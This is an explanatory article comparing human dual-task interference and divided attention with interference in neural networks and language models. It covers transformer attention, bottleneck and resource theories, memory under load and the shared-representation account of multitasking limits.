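# Simultaneous tasks and interference in neural networks, compared with human divided attention

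## What counts as doing two tasks at once, for a person and for a neural network?

Multitasking means carrying out two or more tasks at the same time, and people usually perform worse when they do it. Noba's textbook module *Attention* reports that a driver who talks on the phone may miss the brake lights ahead or react to them late, and is less likely to recognise afterwards things she looked at on the way. Psychologists call it interference when one task or memory impairs performance on another.

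Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, show losses that look similar to those of people doing two tasks at once. A language model (a network that writes text) may answer a question correctly by itself but get it wrong when given a second task along with it. A network that learns a new skill can also lose an old one. These losses may have different causes from the human ones, and it is unclear what "at the same time" means for a brain, and even less clear for a program that does arithmetic.

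### Attention and multitasking in people

William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is, but a 2019 paper by Hommel, Chapman and colleagues is titled *No one knows what attention is*. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, gives a workable definition of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. The limit matters as much as the control, because a system with enough resources to process everything would not need to choose.

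Selective attention is picking out one source or feature and holding back the others. Fu, Weber and colleagues (2020) compare it to a filter in *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* The driver attends selectively when she follows the caller's voice and ignores the quarrel in the back seat. Divided attention is trying to attend to two or more sources or tasks over the same period, as the driver does when she watches the road and follows the call. Herbranson (2017), in *Divided Attention*, gives the example of a bird that pecks at seeds while listening for predators. The instructions can determine which kind of attention an experiment tests. In dichotic listening, a method from the 1950s, a person hears a different message in each ear. The experiment tests selective attention if she is asked to repeat one message, and divided attention if she is asked to monitor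 both.

It is harder to establish whether the driver really does two things at once, because she might be switching quickly between the road and the conversation. Johannsen, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The State-of-the-art of Research into Human Multitasking*, concede that neither "task" nor "simultaneous" has a clear scientific meaning. They settle for a broad definition of multitasking, in which the mental processes that serve several tasks overlap in time.

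Even in the laboratory, it takes work to show that two tasks overlap in time. In *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* (2026), Hirsch, Koch and Bock had 44 people judge digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants. Each trial had two such judgements, and the second item appeared between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds after the first. Because people's speed varies, a gap of 500 milliseconds produces an overlap only when the first response is slow. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also measured the interval from the first response to the second item on each trial, and it predicted the speed of the second response better than the scheduled gap did.

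### How a neural network computes

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. For example, a unit in a network that decides when a car should brake might receive 0.9 for a red light ahead and 0.2 for distance, with weights of 2 and −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which is positive, so the unit passes on 1.6. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A single computation from input to output is called a forward pass. A representation is the pattern of activations a layer uses to encode something, such as the car in front. If two tasks use the same units to encode it, they have a shared representation.

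Training sets the weights. A program compares the network's output with the right answer, turns the difference into an error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Gradient descent adjusts a weight using the gradient, which is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. Suppose a unit has a single input of 1 and a weight of 0.6, so it outputs 0.6 when the right answer is 1. The squared error is 0.16 and the gradient is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.68 and the error falls to about 0.10. Training repeats this step over many examples for every weight in the network. The weights then usually stay fixed while people use the model.

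A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, it processes a stretch of text, called its context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model performs billions of computations for every word. So the model outputs one token at a time but does many calculations in parallel to produce each one.

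### The other meaning of "attention"

Most language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need*, with this formula at its centre:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information to search for, the key describes what the position contains that a search might match, and the value is the information passed on if the search finds that position. Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. Multiplying a query by a key, number by number, and adding the products gives a score for how well they match. Dividing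 by √d keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under these attention weights. Attention weights are computed afresh for each text, whereas connection weights are fixed by training.

Suppose the caller has told the driver that the garage is at exit 10, the school at exit 20 and the station at exit 30. A transformer with this conversation in its context has to complete "for the garage, take exit". Let d be 4 and the query be (1, 1, 1, 1).

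| Item | Key | Match with query | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 10 |
| School | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 20 |
| Station | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 30 |

The weighted average is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 20 + 0.090 × 30, about 14.2. The right item has the largest weight, but the wrong ones pull the average away from 10. If training had produced a garage key with a match of 12 instead of 4, its weight would be 0.99 and the average 10.1. Real values are lists of numbers rather than exit numbers, and later layers can clean up a blurred result, so no model would output "exit 14", but the blending still happens. Vaswani and colleagues note that averaging over positions reduces resolution, and they use multiple "heads" to counteract this.

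An attention head is one copy of this calculation with its own learned queries, keys and values. The original transformer ran eight heads side by side in each layer, and every position in the text had its own query in every head. The weights must sum to one only within a single head and for a single query, so six layers of eight heads reading 1,000 tokens use 48,000 separate sets of weights. One head can put 0.99 of its weight on the road while another puts 0.99 on the phone call, which a driver seems unable to do. Tasks in a transformer are more likely to compete for limited capacity later, where the network combines the heads' outputs into one list of numbers per position (512 in the original model) that every task has to share.

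Lindsay goes further, arguing that this kind of attention has less in common with biological attention than the attention in older network designs did. It has no obvious top-down signal based on what the output requires, and in her view it is more a way of encoding each word in light of its neighbours. The closest psychological parallel may be priming, where one stimulus changes how people process the next. Fu and colleagues call the link between the computer models and psychology "still loose and broad". A limit on human attention is therefore no evidence for a limit on transformer attention, or vice versa.

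### Multitasking and multi-task learning

Multi-task learning is often confused with multitasking. Multi-task learning is training one network on several tasks, while multitasking is carrying out several tasks at the same time. For networks, *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) defines multitasking more strictly, requiring the tasks to run within one forward pass.

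Ravi and colleagues define a task as a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output. A driver on a phone call has two inputs, the road and the caller's voice, and two outputs, her hands and her speech. That makes four possible tasks: steering by what she sees, describing what she sees, steering by spoken directions, and conversing. A network could become good at all four by training on them one at a time. That would be successful multi-task learning, but it wouldn't show whether the network can steer by the road and converse in the same pass, because it never trained on doing both at once. Shared representations usually speed up learning, but they can also let signals for one task leak into another, which Ravi and colleagues call cross-talk. They suggest that the same trade-off may explain why people can talk while walking but cannot do two sums in their heads at once.

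A language model that translates, summarises and writes code has shown that it learned many tasks, but not that it can do them at the same time. Ravi and colleagues also require each task to have its own output, and an ordinary language model has only one, the next token. Tests on language models therefore have to loosen the definition, either by looking for two computations in progress within a single pass or by asking for one reply that covers two tasks. In the second case, the model may well be doing the tasks in turn, like a driver who stops talking at a junction.

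### Where interference can arise

The driver's phone call can go wrong in three quite different ways, and each has a counterpart in networks.

A driver talking on the phone may be working out what to say when the car ahead brakes. The two tasks then interfere because both are active at once. In a neural network, this kind of interference arises when two tasks need the same units for different purposes in the same forward pass. It should vanish as soon as one task stops, as when the driver hangs up and her driving recovers.

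Suppose a caller tells a driver to take exit 12, then a minute later changes it to exit 14. If the driver takes exit 12 anyway, the two exit numbers have competed in memory, and steering had no part in the interference. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older material gets in the way of recalling newer material. In retroactive interference, newer material blocks older material. A language model can make the same mistake when both numbers are in its context. However, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, point out that a transformer's attention has lossless access to everything earlier in the text, whereas human memory is limited. For the model, "exit 14" has not faded, but it has to be selected over "exit 12", which is just as available.

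Researchers can look for such competition by measuring how widely the attention weights are spread. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes work by Ryu and Lewis, among others, that treats queries as retrieval cues and measures the entropy of the weights. Entropy is low when one item gets nearly all the weight and high when many items share it. In the worked example, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have an entropy of 1.20 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three items. The sharper garage key lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. Diffuse attention can be a sign that items are competing for retrieval, but a task may also require gathering information from several places, and Lindsay warns that attention weights do not always explain what a model does.

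The remaining case, a conflict between old and new learning, takes longer to show up. The driver learned in Britain and moves to France, and on an empty road she drifts to the left. Hanging up the phone would not help her. In a network, this conflict is in the weights. If an earlier task needed the unit's weight to stay at 0.6, each step towards 1 that improves the new task damages the old one, and plain gradient descent on the new examples does nothing to prevent this. Researchers call an abrupt and severe loss of old learning catastrophic forgetting. Old learning can also help, as when the driver does not have to relearn what a clutch is for. This benefit is called transfer.

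The duration of the damage distinguishes these cases fairly well. Deleting a misleading sentence from the context should resolve a conflict between items there, but it cannot restore a skill that training has overwritten.

### What a fair comparison needs

The starting point is a baseline: each task alone, by the same person or the same network. Dual-task cost is the drop in speed or accuracy when a second task joins the first. For accuracy it fits into a formula, one that researchers used on tennis players in *Acute Salivary Biomarker, Cognitive, and Tennis Performance Responses to Tennis-Specific Exercise*:

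cost (%) = (single-task accuracy − dual-task accuracy) / single-task accuracy × 100

An experiment on doing two tasks at once has to measure performance on both. A driver on the phone can keep steering well by giving the caller poor answers, and a study that measures only her steering will find no interference. Dai and Fan (2026) found a similar case in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, when they asked models to count identical items while applying a rule to a grid. Claude Sonnet 5 could still count sequences 89% as long as those it could count when counting was its only task, but it got the grid right only 65% of the time.

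A solo baseline is not enough, because adding a second task also adds material. The driver hears more as well as doing more. Noba reports a control for this from Strayer and Johnston (2001). Phone conversations impaired driving, whether or not the phone was hands-free, but listening to the radio or a recorded book did not produce the same impairments, so sound alone was evidently not the problem. For a language model, the equivalent control is extra text of the same length that demands little work. Dai and Fan used a grid with its answer already printed, and a reading question. Under the grid rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting range fell to 0.81 of its solo value, but a matched-length control alone lowered it to 0.91, and the difference was too small to separate from chance. Single runs can also mislead. Another second task seemed to cut the range by 36% and 28% in single runs of two models,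 but over five runs the effect could not be distinguished from the controls.

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) describes a test for both people and models that separates the effect of solving sums from the effect of having them in the text. Participants read a sentence and answered a question about it. In the single condition, the sentence appeared alone. In the noisy condition, sums appeared between its words and participants had to ignore them. In the dual condition, they had to solve the sums as well. On odd sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", people scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.75 respectively. The dual-task score was therefore 18% lower than the single-condition score, but only 11% lower than the noisy-condition score. Of the 17 points lost between the single and dual conditions, 8 were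 already lost in the noisy condition. These proportions are rough because only 14 people took part, too few for Emura and Sugawara to run statistical tests.

Tasks need to be matched for difficulty as well as length. In a 2018 address reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen observed that skilled drivers can follow a podcast on a good road but struggle when conditions get worse. A sum that is hard for a person may be trivial for a model. Dai and Fan set their rule tasks at 60% of what each model could manage alone, and researchers could do the same with people.

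Psychologists rely heavily on response time, measured in milliseconds, to detect interference between tasks. A standard forward pass takes about the same amount of arithmetic whether the question is easy or hard, so its duration is a poor measure of difficulty. Models that write out their reasoning use more tokens on some problems, which is loosely analogous to taking longer, but nobody knows how to convert tokens into milliseconds. Accuracy works for both people and models, provided that neither scores so close to perfect that interference would not show.

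People also have to do the same items as the models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark of distractors and secondary tasks, but its expectations for people are hypotheses drawn from earlier studies, for example that a secondary task would slow them down and might make them less accurate. These hypotheses are sensible, but they cannot show whether a person and a model would have trouble with the same question.

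## What does dividing attention cost people, in performance and in memory?

People respond more slowly while dividing their attention and remember less afterwards. Psychologists have mostly studied these two effects in separate experiments and explained them with separate theories. The slowing is easier to measure precisely, because researchers can time responses to the millisecond.

### The queue for decisions

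In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses one key if it is high and another if it is low. A moment later a letter appears on a screen, and she says whether it is a vowel or a consonant. She usually answers the tone about as fast as she would have without the letter. Her answer to the letter is delayed, and the delay grows as the gap between the tone and the letter shrinks. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The digit and letter experiment by Hirsch and colleagues was of this type. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* traces the research back to 1931, when Telford observed that people do worse on reaction-time tasks as the time between trials shrinks.

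According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, even pressing a button can delay the next response by half a second or more. In a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, a half-second delay would add about 7 metres to the stopping distance.

The best-known explanation is the response-selection bottleneck model, championed by the psychologist Harold Pashler. It breaks each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and executing it. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* summarizes evidence that perception and movement for two tasks mostly run in parallel, but people choose responses one at a time. So they can't choose a response to the letter until they have chosen one to the tone.

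Say that perception takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100. Either task alone then takes 350 milliseconds. Now let the letter appear 50 milliseconds after the tone:

| Stage | Tone | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus appears | 0 ms | 50 ms |
| Perception | 0–100 ms | 50–150 ms |
| Waiting | none | 150–250 ms |
| Choosing the response | 100–250 ms | 250–400 ms |
| Executing the response | 250–350 ms | 400–500 ms |
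| Response time, from the stimulus | 350 ms | 450 ms |

The person has recognised the letter by 150 milliseconds, but she is busy with the tone until 250, so she loses 100 milliseconds. With these stage lengths, the rule for any gap between tone and letter is:

response time to the letter = 350 + max(0, 150 − gap)

When a tone and a letter appear together, a person takes 500 milliseconds to respond to the letter. If the letter appears 100 milliseconds after the tone, she takes 400. At gaps of 150 milliseconds or more there is no delay, because she has finished deciding about the tone before she needs to decide about the letter. Below 150, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to her response to the letter. Her response to the tone takes 350 milliseconds at every gap.

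A less obvious prediction is that making the letter harder to recognise won't slow her response to it when the gap is short. If the experimenter blurs the letter, recognising it takes 160 milliseconds instead of 100. At a gap of 50, she now recognises it at 210 milliseconds, which is still before she has finished with the tone at 250. Her response time stays at 450 because the extra recognition time falls within the wait. At a gap of 300 she has no wait, so the blur slows her response by the full 60 milliseconds. If the experimenter instead makes the decision about the letter harder, her response slows by the extra time at every gap. Psychologists use this comparison, called the locus-of-slack method, to work out which stage a given difficulty affects.

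Hundreds of studies have used the method, and their results mostly point to response selection as the source of the interference. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations* objects that none of this explains why choosing a response should overload more easily than seeing or moving. That seems to me a valid criticism of the model as an explanation, but it doesn't affect the model's timing predictions.

 

Researchers also disagree about whether the bottleneck is built in. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes one view that the mind can select only one response at a time, and another that people choose to work serially as a strategy. Practice can shorten the delay, but *Electrophysiological examination of response-related interference while dual-tasking* cites cases where the delay remained after extensive training.

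Tasks can also interfere with each other outside response selection. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* points to limits even in tasks so simple that they involve no choice of response. Hazeltine and Schumacher (2016), in *Understanding Central Processes*, doubt that perception and response are separate stages. They describe an experiment by Schneider in which people switched between judging whether a word named something small or large and whether it named something living or non-living, using the same two keys for both. People were faster when both rules pointed to the same key, even though no word appeared twice, so the rule they were not using still affected them. The experiment involved task switching rather than overlapping tasks, but its result does not fit a simple queue, in which a task has no influence until its turn comes.

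### One pool of capacity or several

Daniel Kahneman proposed in the 1970s that people have a limited pool of mental capacity, which they can spread over several tasks. On this view, two tasks interfere when together they demand more capacity than is available. People can still do both at the same time, but both may slow down.

In the tone and letter example, the two accounts predict different response times for the tone but the same response time for the letter, so only the tone response can distinguish them. The stage lengths are the same in both accounts, but in the second the person splits her capacity equally whenever she has two decisions to make. She works on the tone alone from 100 to 150 milliseconds, leaving 100 milliseconds of work on that decision. She then works on both decisions at half speed, so she settles the tone at 350 and answers it at 450, 100 milliseconds later than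 under the bottleneck model. By 350 she has also done 100 of the 150 milliseconds of work on the letter. She finishes the remaining 50 at full speed and answers the letter at 500, the same time as under the bottleneck model.

In most experiments the response to the tone hardly changes, which favours a bottleneck over a shared pool. However, *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures* notes that people in these experiments are told to give the first task priority. Someone with a flexible pool who followed that instruction would give the tone everything it needed and the letter whatever was left, and would produce the same response times as someone with a bottleneck. So the standard result is weaker evidence against a shared pool than it first appears.

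A typing experiment by Shaffer (1975) is also hard for the pool theory to explain. In one condition, people copy-typed a text they could see while repeating speech aloud as they heard it. In the other, they typed from dictation while reading a text aloud. Both conditions involve listening, looking, speaking and typing at the same time, yet people learned the first fairly easily and found the second considerably harder. If only the total demand on one pool mattered, it is not obvious why swapping the inputs and outputs should make so much difference. The theory could treat reading aloud and taking dictation as each more demanding, but it would then need a measure of demand that does not come from the interference itself.

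Multiple-resource theory better explains why some pairs of tasks interfere more than others. Allport, Antonis and Reynolds argued in 1972 that a complex task depends on several specialised processors, many of which other tasks also use. Two tasks can truly run together only if they need different processors. Echoing speech turns sound into speech, and copy-typing turns print into finger movements, so the two tasks have little in common. Someone who reads aloud while taking dictation has to turn print into the sound of words while hearing other words, and spell the dictated words while looking at the spelling of different ones.

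This theory does not limit the number of resources, so a theorist can explain almost any interference by adding another resource that both tasks share. That explanation is circular unless something independent of the experiment identifies the resource. The theory also has difficulty explaining interference between tasks that seem to have nothing in common. A hands-free phone call uses the ears and voice, while driving uses the eyes and hands, yet the call still impairs the driving.

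The single pool has a similar problem, since it is unclear what the capacity consists of. People rely on the prefrontal cortex for controlled behaviour, and it has about three billion neurons, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to explain why they can manage only one demanding task at a time. Hirst, Spelke and colleagues (1980) offered a more radical objection in *Dividing Attention Without Alternation or Automaticity*, treating attention as a skill that improves with practice. They followed up on earlier work in which two people were trained to take dictation while reading stories with understanding.

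These theories can be compatible, since choosing a response might be one of several resources, but one that is hard to split. The bottleneck model works best for two quick decisions a fraction of a second apart, while multiple-resource theory is better at explaining longer tasks whose content overlaps. Both kinds of evidence also appear in memory research.

### Learning and remembering under load

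A second task can interfere with memory while a person is learning something (encoding) or trying to remember it (retrieval). Fergus Craik and colleagues studied these stages separately in four experiments, reported in *The effects of divided attention on encoding and retrieval processes* (1996). People heard lists of words or word pairs, and later recalled them aloud or took a recognition test. So that the second task would not simply drown out the words, people responded by hand to a continuous series of signals on a screen, and the experimenters timed their responses.

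People who did the second task while learning words remembered far fewer of them, but responded only slightly more slowly to the signals. Doing the second task while remembering the words reduced memory little or not at all, but slowed responses to the signals more, especially in free recall, where people had to produce the words without cues. When told to concentrate on the words during learning, people remembered more of them but responded more slowly to the signals. Concentrating on the words during retrieval did not change how many they remembered.

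In *Is retrieval from memory 'automatic'?*, Craik describes a later study that he published with two colleagues in 2018. In it, 48 students learned lists of 18 words. For some lists, they also listened to a string of digits, either while learning the words or during the memory test, and called out whenever they heard three odd digits in a row.

| When people did the digit task | Loss in recall | Loss in recognition | Odd-digit runs they caught |
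|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | – | – | 96% |
| While learning | 16 points | 15 points | 57% |
| During the test | 9 points | 6 points | 73% in recall, 62% in recognition |

The losses are in percentage points against full attention. The digit task suffered in every condition, so people were not protecting one task by ignoring the other. Dividing attention during the test caused a smaller loss than dividing it during learning, though some earlier experiments had suggested it would cause none. *Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding* reports a similar pattern in 68 people, who scored 0.88 on recognition with full attention, 0.76 with a second task during the test and 0.64 with one during learning.

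Dividing attention can also slow people down without reliably lowering their accuracy. In a second experiment in the 2018 study, 24 people learned word pairs with full attention, then judged whether each pair on a test was one they had seen. During the test, they also pressed a key to show which of four boxes held an asterisk. Their memory accuracy was 83% without the asterisk task and 76% to 80% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they were slower at both tasks when they did them together, and the faster they did one, the slower they did the other. Craik concludes that remembering is not automatic and that both tasks draw on a shared pool of attention, much as Kahneman proposed.

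Other results fit the idea that people have several separate attentional resources better than the idea of a single pool. *Factors modulating the effect of divided attention during retrieval of words* tested which second tasks disrupt free recall of words. Judging the sounds of nonsense words disrupted recall far more than judging the meaning of pictures. So the overlap in content that made Shaffer's dictation condition hard also seems to matter when people search their memory. Craik's original experiments used visual signals and manual responses, which overlap less with words, and this may explain why dividing attention during retrieval impaired memory so little.

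Ünver and Günseli (2026), in *Investigating effects of divided attention at test on memory accessibility and precision*, suspected that the usual tests, which score memory for a word as right or wrong, may miss a slight decline. They had 44 students learn the angles at which pictures of everyday objects appeared, six objects at a time. After 15 seconds of mental arithmetic, the students turned each object to the angle they remembered. On half of the trials, they first had to find a red star among other objects and remember which side of the screen it was on. Their errors were larger on those trials. A second experiment with 44 people gave the same result, even though they reported the star's side before turning the object and so had nothing extra to keep in mind.

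An error can mean that the person has a vague memory or that she has no memory and is guessing. Ünver and Günseli tried to separate these with a mixture model, which treats the errors as a blend of two patterns:

distribution of errors = (1 − g) × bell curve around the true angle + g × flat line

Here g is the share of guesses, which land anywhere with equal probability, and the width of the bell curve shows how precise the remembered angles are. Under load, g rose and the width stayed the same. In this model, that would mean people retrieved fewer memories, but with the same precision. A model with a single number for memory strength, and no separate category of guesses, fitted the data better. It is therefore safer to conclude that load weakened retrieval, and to leave open whether some memories became wholly inaccessible.

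Guez and Naveh-Benjamin (2013), in *The Asymmetrical Effects of Divided Attention on Encoding and Retrieval Processes*, question how the effects of divided attention on learning and retrieval are compared. A second task during learning affects what people remember later, but researchers usually measure the effect of a second task during retrieval by what people remember at that moment. To make the comparison fairer, Guez and Naveh-Benjamin added a second test, which measured how well people later remembered what they had retrieved on the first. They suggest that this difference in what the tests measure explains at least part of the gap between learning and retrieval.

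Memory also suffers more when the second task is harder, with details affected before gist. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* reviews experiments that separated exact memory for an item from memory for its gist, in which people listened to tones while studying. When people had to respond to only a single pitch, neither kind of memory suffered. When they had to tell two pitches apart, their exact memory for the studied items got worse. With three pitches, they also lost some of the gist memory they would otherwise have used to judge similar new items.

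### What people hold on to

Forgetting a third of a list matters less if it is the unimportant third. *Prioritizing meaning* gives the example of a patient who would do better to remember the name of a new medicine than the name of the receptionist. Alan Castel and colleagues study this using value-directed remembering, in which people earn points for each word they recall and some words are worth more than others. *Strategy effects and value directed recall of sub- and supra-span word lists* (Babu, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) notes that numerous studies have found better memory for high-value items.

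Picking out the valuable words and working harder on them takes attention, so a second task might weaken this preference. Middlebrooks, Kerr and Castel (2017) tested this in *Selectively Distracted* with 192 students, who studied six lists of 20 words worth 1 to 10 points each. Some studied with full attention, some with music playing, and some while listening for runs of three odd digits. Music did not significantly reduce recall, but the digit task cut it from 39% to 26%. Each extra point raised the odds of recalling a word by a factor of about 1.17, and this effect did not differ significantly between the groups. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about 67 to 1.

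That does not mean the valuable words were safe. Middlebrooks and colleagues write that memory for the higher-value words did not differ significantly between conditions, but the equation they fitted to the data implies a loss at both ends of the scale. Working it through for an average participant gives:

| Word's value | Chance of recall, full attention | Chance of recall, digit task |
|---|---|---|
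| 10 points | 55% | 41% |
| 1 point | 22% | 13% |

Dividing attention did not change people's preference for valuable words, measured by how steeply the odds of recall rose with a word's value. It reduced the chance of recall by about a quarter for ten-point words and about two fifths for one-point words.

In the digit task, though, people caught fewer than 2 of the 8 runs in each list, so they may have largely ignored it. In a follow-up with 96 students, Middlebrooks and colleagues used tone tasks instead, and people got between 66% and 78% of the tone judgements right. Their recall fell from 39% to between 21% and 26%, depending on the task, and their preference for valuable words again showed no significant change. They also did not neglect the tones when a valuable word was on the screen.

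Later studies have been less reassuring. Murphy, Schwartz and Castel (2023), in *Value-Directed Retrieval*, used words worth 1 to 20 points and scored people with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (score − chance score) / (ideal score − chance score)

The ideal score is what a person would have got by recalling the same number of words, all from the most valuable ones. The chance score is the number of words she recalled times the average value, 10.5. Someone who recalls three words worth 20, 15 and 6 points scores 41. Her ideal score is 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 and her chance score is 31.5, so her selectivity is (41 − 31.5) / (57 − 31.5), or 0.37. A score of 1 means she recalled only the most valuable words, and 0 means value made no difference to what she recalled.

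Students in the first experiment recalled 41% of the words with full attention and 30% with the digit task during learning. Their average selectivity was 0.34 with full attention and 0.20 with the digit task, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. These students, too, caught fewer than a third of the digit runs. *Responsible attention* reported a similar but smaller effect, with each extra point multiplying the odds of recall by 1.22 with full attention and by 1.18 with divided attention. Even with divided attention, people in both studies clearly favoured the valuable words.

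The kind of second task probably accounts for some of the disagreement. *Divided Attention Selectively Impairs Value-Directed Encoding* (Elliott, 2019) compared several. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary of the results Elliott published with Gene Brewer, generating random numbers and a difficult tone task made people less selective, while an easy tone task and repeating speech sounds did not. In another study that Murphy and colleagues review, people had to remember where items of different value were on a display. They stayed selective when the second task used sounds, or visual judgements unrelated to location, but not when it was both visual and spatial. Multiple-resource theory would predict this pattern, with selectivity suffering most when both tasks need the same resources.

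When a second task makes people less selective, it does so during learning. Murphy and colleagues also gave people a second task during the recall test, either identifying tones or deciding whether spoken words named animals or manmade objects. Selectivity was 0.31 with full attention, 0.35 with the tones and 0.31 with the spoken words, although the spoken words reduced overall recall from 41% to 35%. People also tended to recall the most valuable words first, whether or not they had a second task. *Responsible remembering*, a review of this research, concludes that partial attention may be enough to retrieve important information but not to select it in the first place. Knowlton and Castel (2022) likewise argue that value acts mainly during learning, making valuable items easier to retrieve later.

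Murphy and colleagues used themed lists, such as things to take on a camping trip, as a more realistic test than items with assigned point values, and asked people to rank the items by importance. A second task during learning cut recall from 52% to 38%, but average selectivity for important items was no lower than with full attention (0.25 against 0.19, a difference that was not significant). People ranked the items after the recall test, so they may have judged items important partly because they had remembered them.

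Older adults show the same split between how much they remember and what they remember. They often remember less overall, but *Strategic value directed remembering in younger and older adults* (2025) cites a long series of studies in which they still favoured valuable information.

A comparison with neural networks therefore needs to consider how the loss is distributed as well as its size. The students whose recall fell from 39% to 26% still recalled ten-point words about three times as often as one-point words, and people in Craik's experiments could shift the loss from one task to the other by concentrating on the first. A network with the same average loss might instead lose 13 points evenly across all its items, or lose one task entirely while keeping the other intact.

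## Why do shared representations stop a network from running tasks in parallel?

Psychologists who explain interference by shared resources have usually had to infer the sharing from the interference itself, which makes the explanation circular. In a neural network, researchers can see which units each task uses before they run two tasks together. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, use this to make calculations from multiple-resource theory. They propose that two tasks clash when they need the same units to hold different information at the same time. If enough tasks share units in this way, even a very large network, and perhaps a brain, could run only a few tasks at once.

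The proposal also changes the role of cognitive control, the ability to follow a goal despite habit or distraction. Musslick and colleagues think control holds tasks back to keep them from interfering with each other. Control is therefore always at work when people can manage only one task, but in their view the interference causes the limit. Psychologists have often treated control itself as the scarce resource, like the processor of an early computer, which carried out one instruction at a time.

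They also compare control to traffic lights. A light makes cars wait because two roads cross. Engineers could replace every light with a bridge, but bridges cost more and take longer to build. Similarly, a network could give every task its own units, but sharing units usually makes new tasks quicker to learn.

Limited working memory, the small store in which people hold information they are using, is another possible explanation for the limit, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Estimates of its capacity range from two to seven items, whereas in most theories, people can do only one demanding task at a time.

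### The network and its task units

The network is based on a 1990 model of the Stroop task by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland. In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red ink, and names the ink colour. People are slower and make more errors when the word and the ink colour differ, because reading is a stronger habit than naming colours.

There are four groups of units. Stimulus units encode what is on the screen, with one unit for each colour and one for each word. Task units encode the instruction, with one unit for each task. Both groups feed the hidden units, which in turn feed the output units, and these stand for the possible responses. The task units also feed the output units directly, and they do the work of control. Each hidden or output unit adds up its weighted inputs and computes:

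activity = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − 2))

The bias of −2 keeps a hidden unit's activity low until other input raises it. Suppose a stimulus adds 1 to the unit's weighted sum and the task unit adds 2. With the task unit off, the stimulus raises the hidden unit's activity from 0.12 to 0.27. With the task unit on, the stimulus raises it from 0.50 to 0.73, a larger increase, so the hidden unit sends a stronger signal onwards. Any number of task units can be on at once, so any limit on multitasking must come from elsewhere in the network.

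The network also needs an extra part to produce response times. For each kind of response, such as speech, the possible answers race towards a threshold, with some random noise. The first to reach it becomes the network's answer, and the time it took is the response time.

### Three tasks on one small network

Suppose a network sees a word in coloured ink and is trained to name the ink colour aloud and to press a key for the word. Its colour units connect only to speech, and its word units connect only to the keys. If it sees GREEN in red ink and has to do both tasks, it should say "red" and press the green key. With both task units on, speech receives only "red" and the keys receive only "green", so the network can do both tasks in the same pass.

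Now the trainer teaches a third task, pressing the key for the colour, and the network uses the colour units it already has. When GREEN appears in red ink, the network is asked only to name the colour and press the key for the word. But the first task needs the colour units to be active and the second needs the keys to be active, so "red" now reaches the keys as well. If all the connections have a strength of 1, the red key and the green key each receive a signal of 1, and the network can only guess. If practice has made the connections from colour to keys twice as strong, the red key receives a signal of 2 and the network presses the wrong key.

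Control cannot stop the leak while both tasks are running. Turning down the colour units would stop it but also prevent the naming, and turning down the keys would prevent the response to the word. The only safe policy is to run one task at a time. The leak is harmless when the ink and the word agree, but with four colours and four words chosen independently, they disagree three-quarters of the time.

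No other pair of these tasks is safe either:

| Tasks to run together | Source of the clash |
|---|---|
| Name the colour; press the key for the word | The colour units also feed the keys |
| Name the colour; press the key for the colour | Both need the colour units |
| Press the key for the colour; press the key for the word | Both need the keys |

The tasks in the middle row conflict because Musslick and colleagues assume that each task has its own stimulus, chosen independently of the other's, and one set of colour units cannot encode red for one task and blue for the other. A person could easily name a colour and press its key, but they would count two responses to a single colour as one task. They call a conflict over shared inputs or outputs structural dependence, and a conflict that arises through a third task functional dependence.

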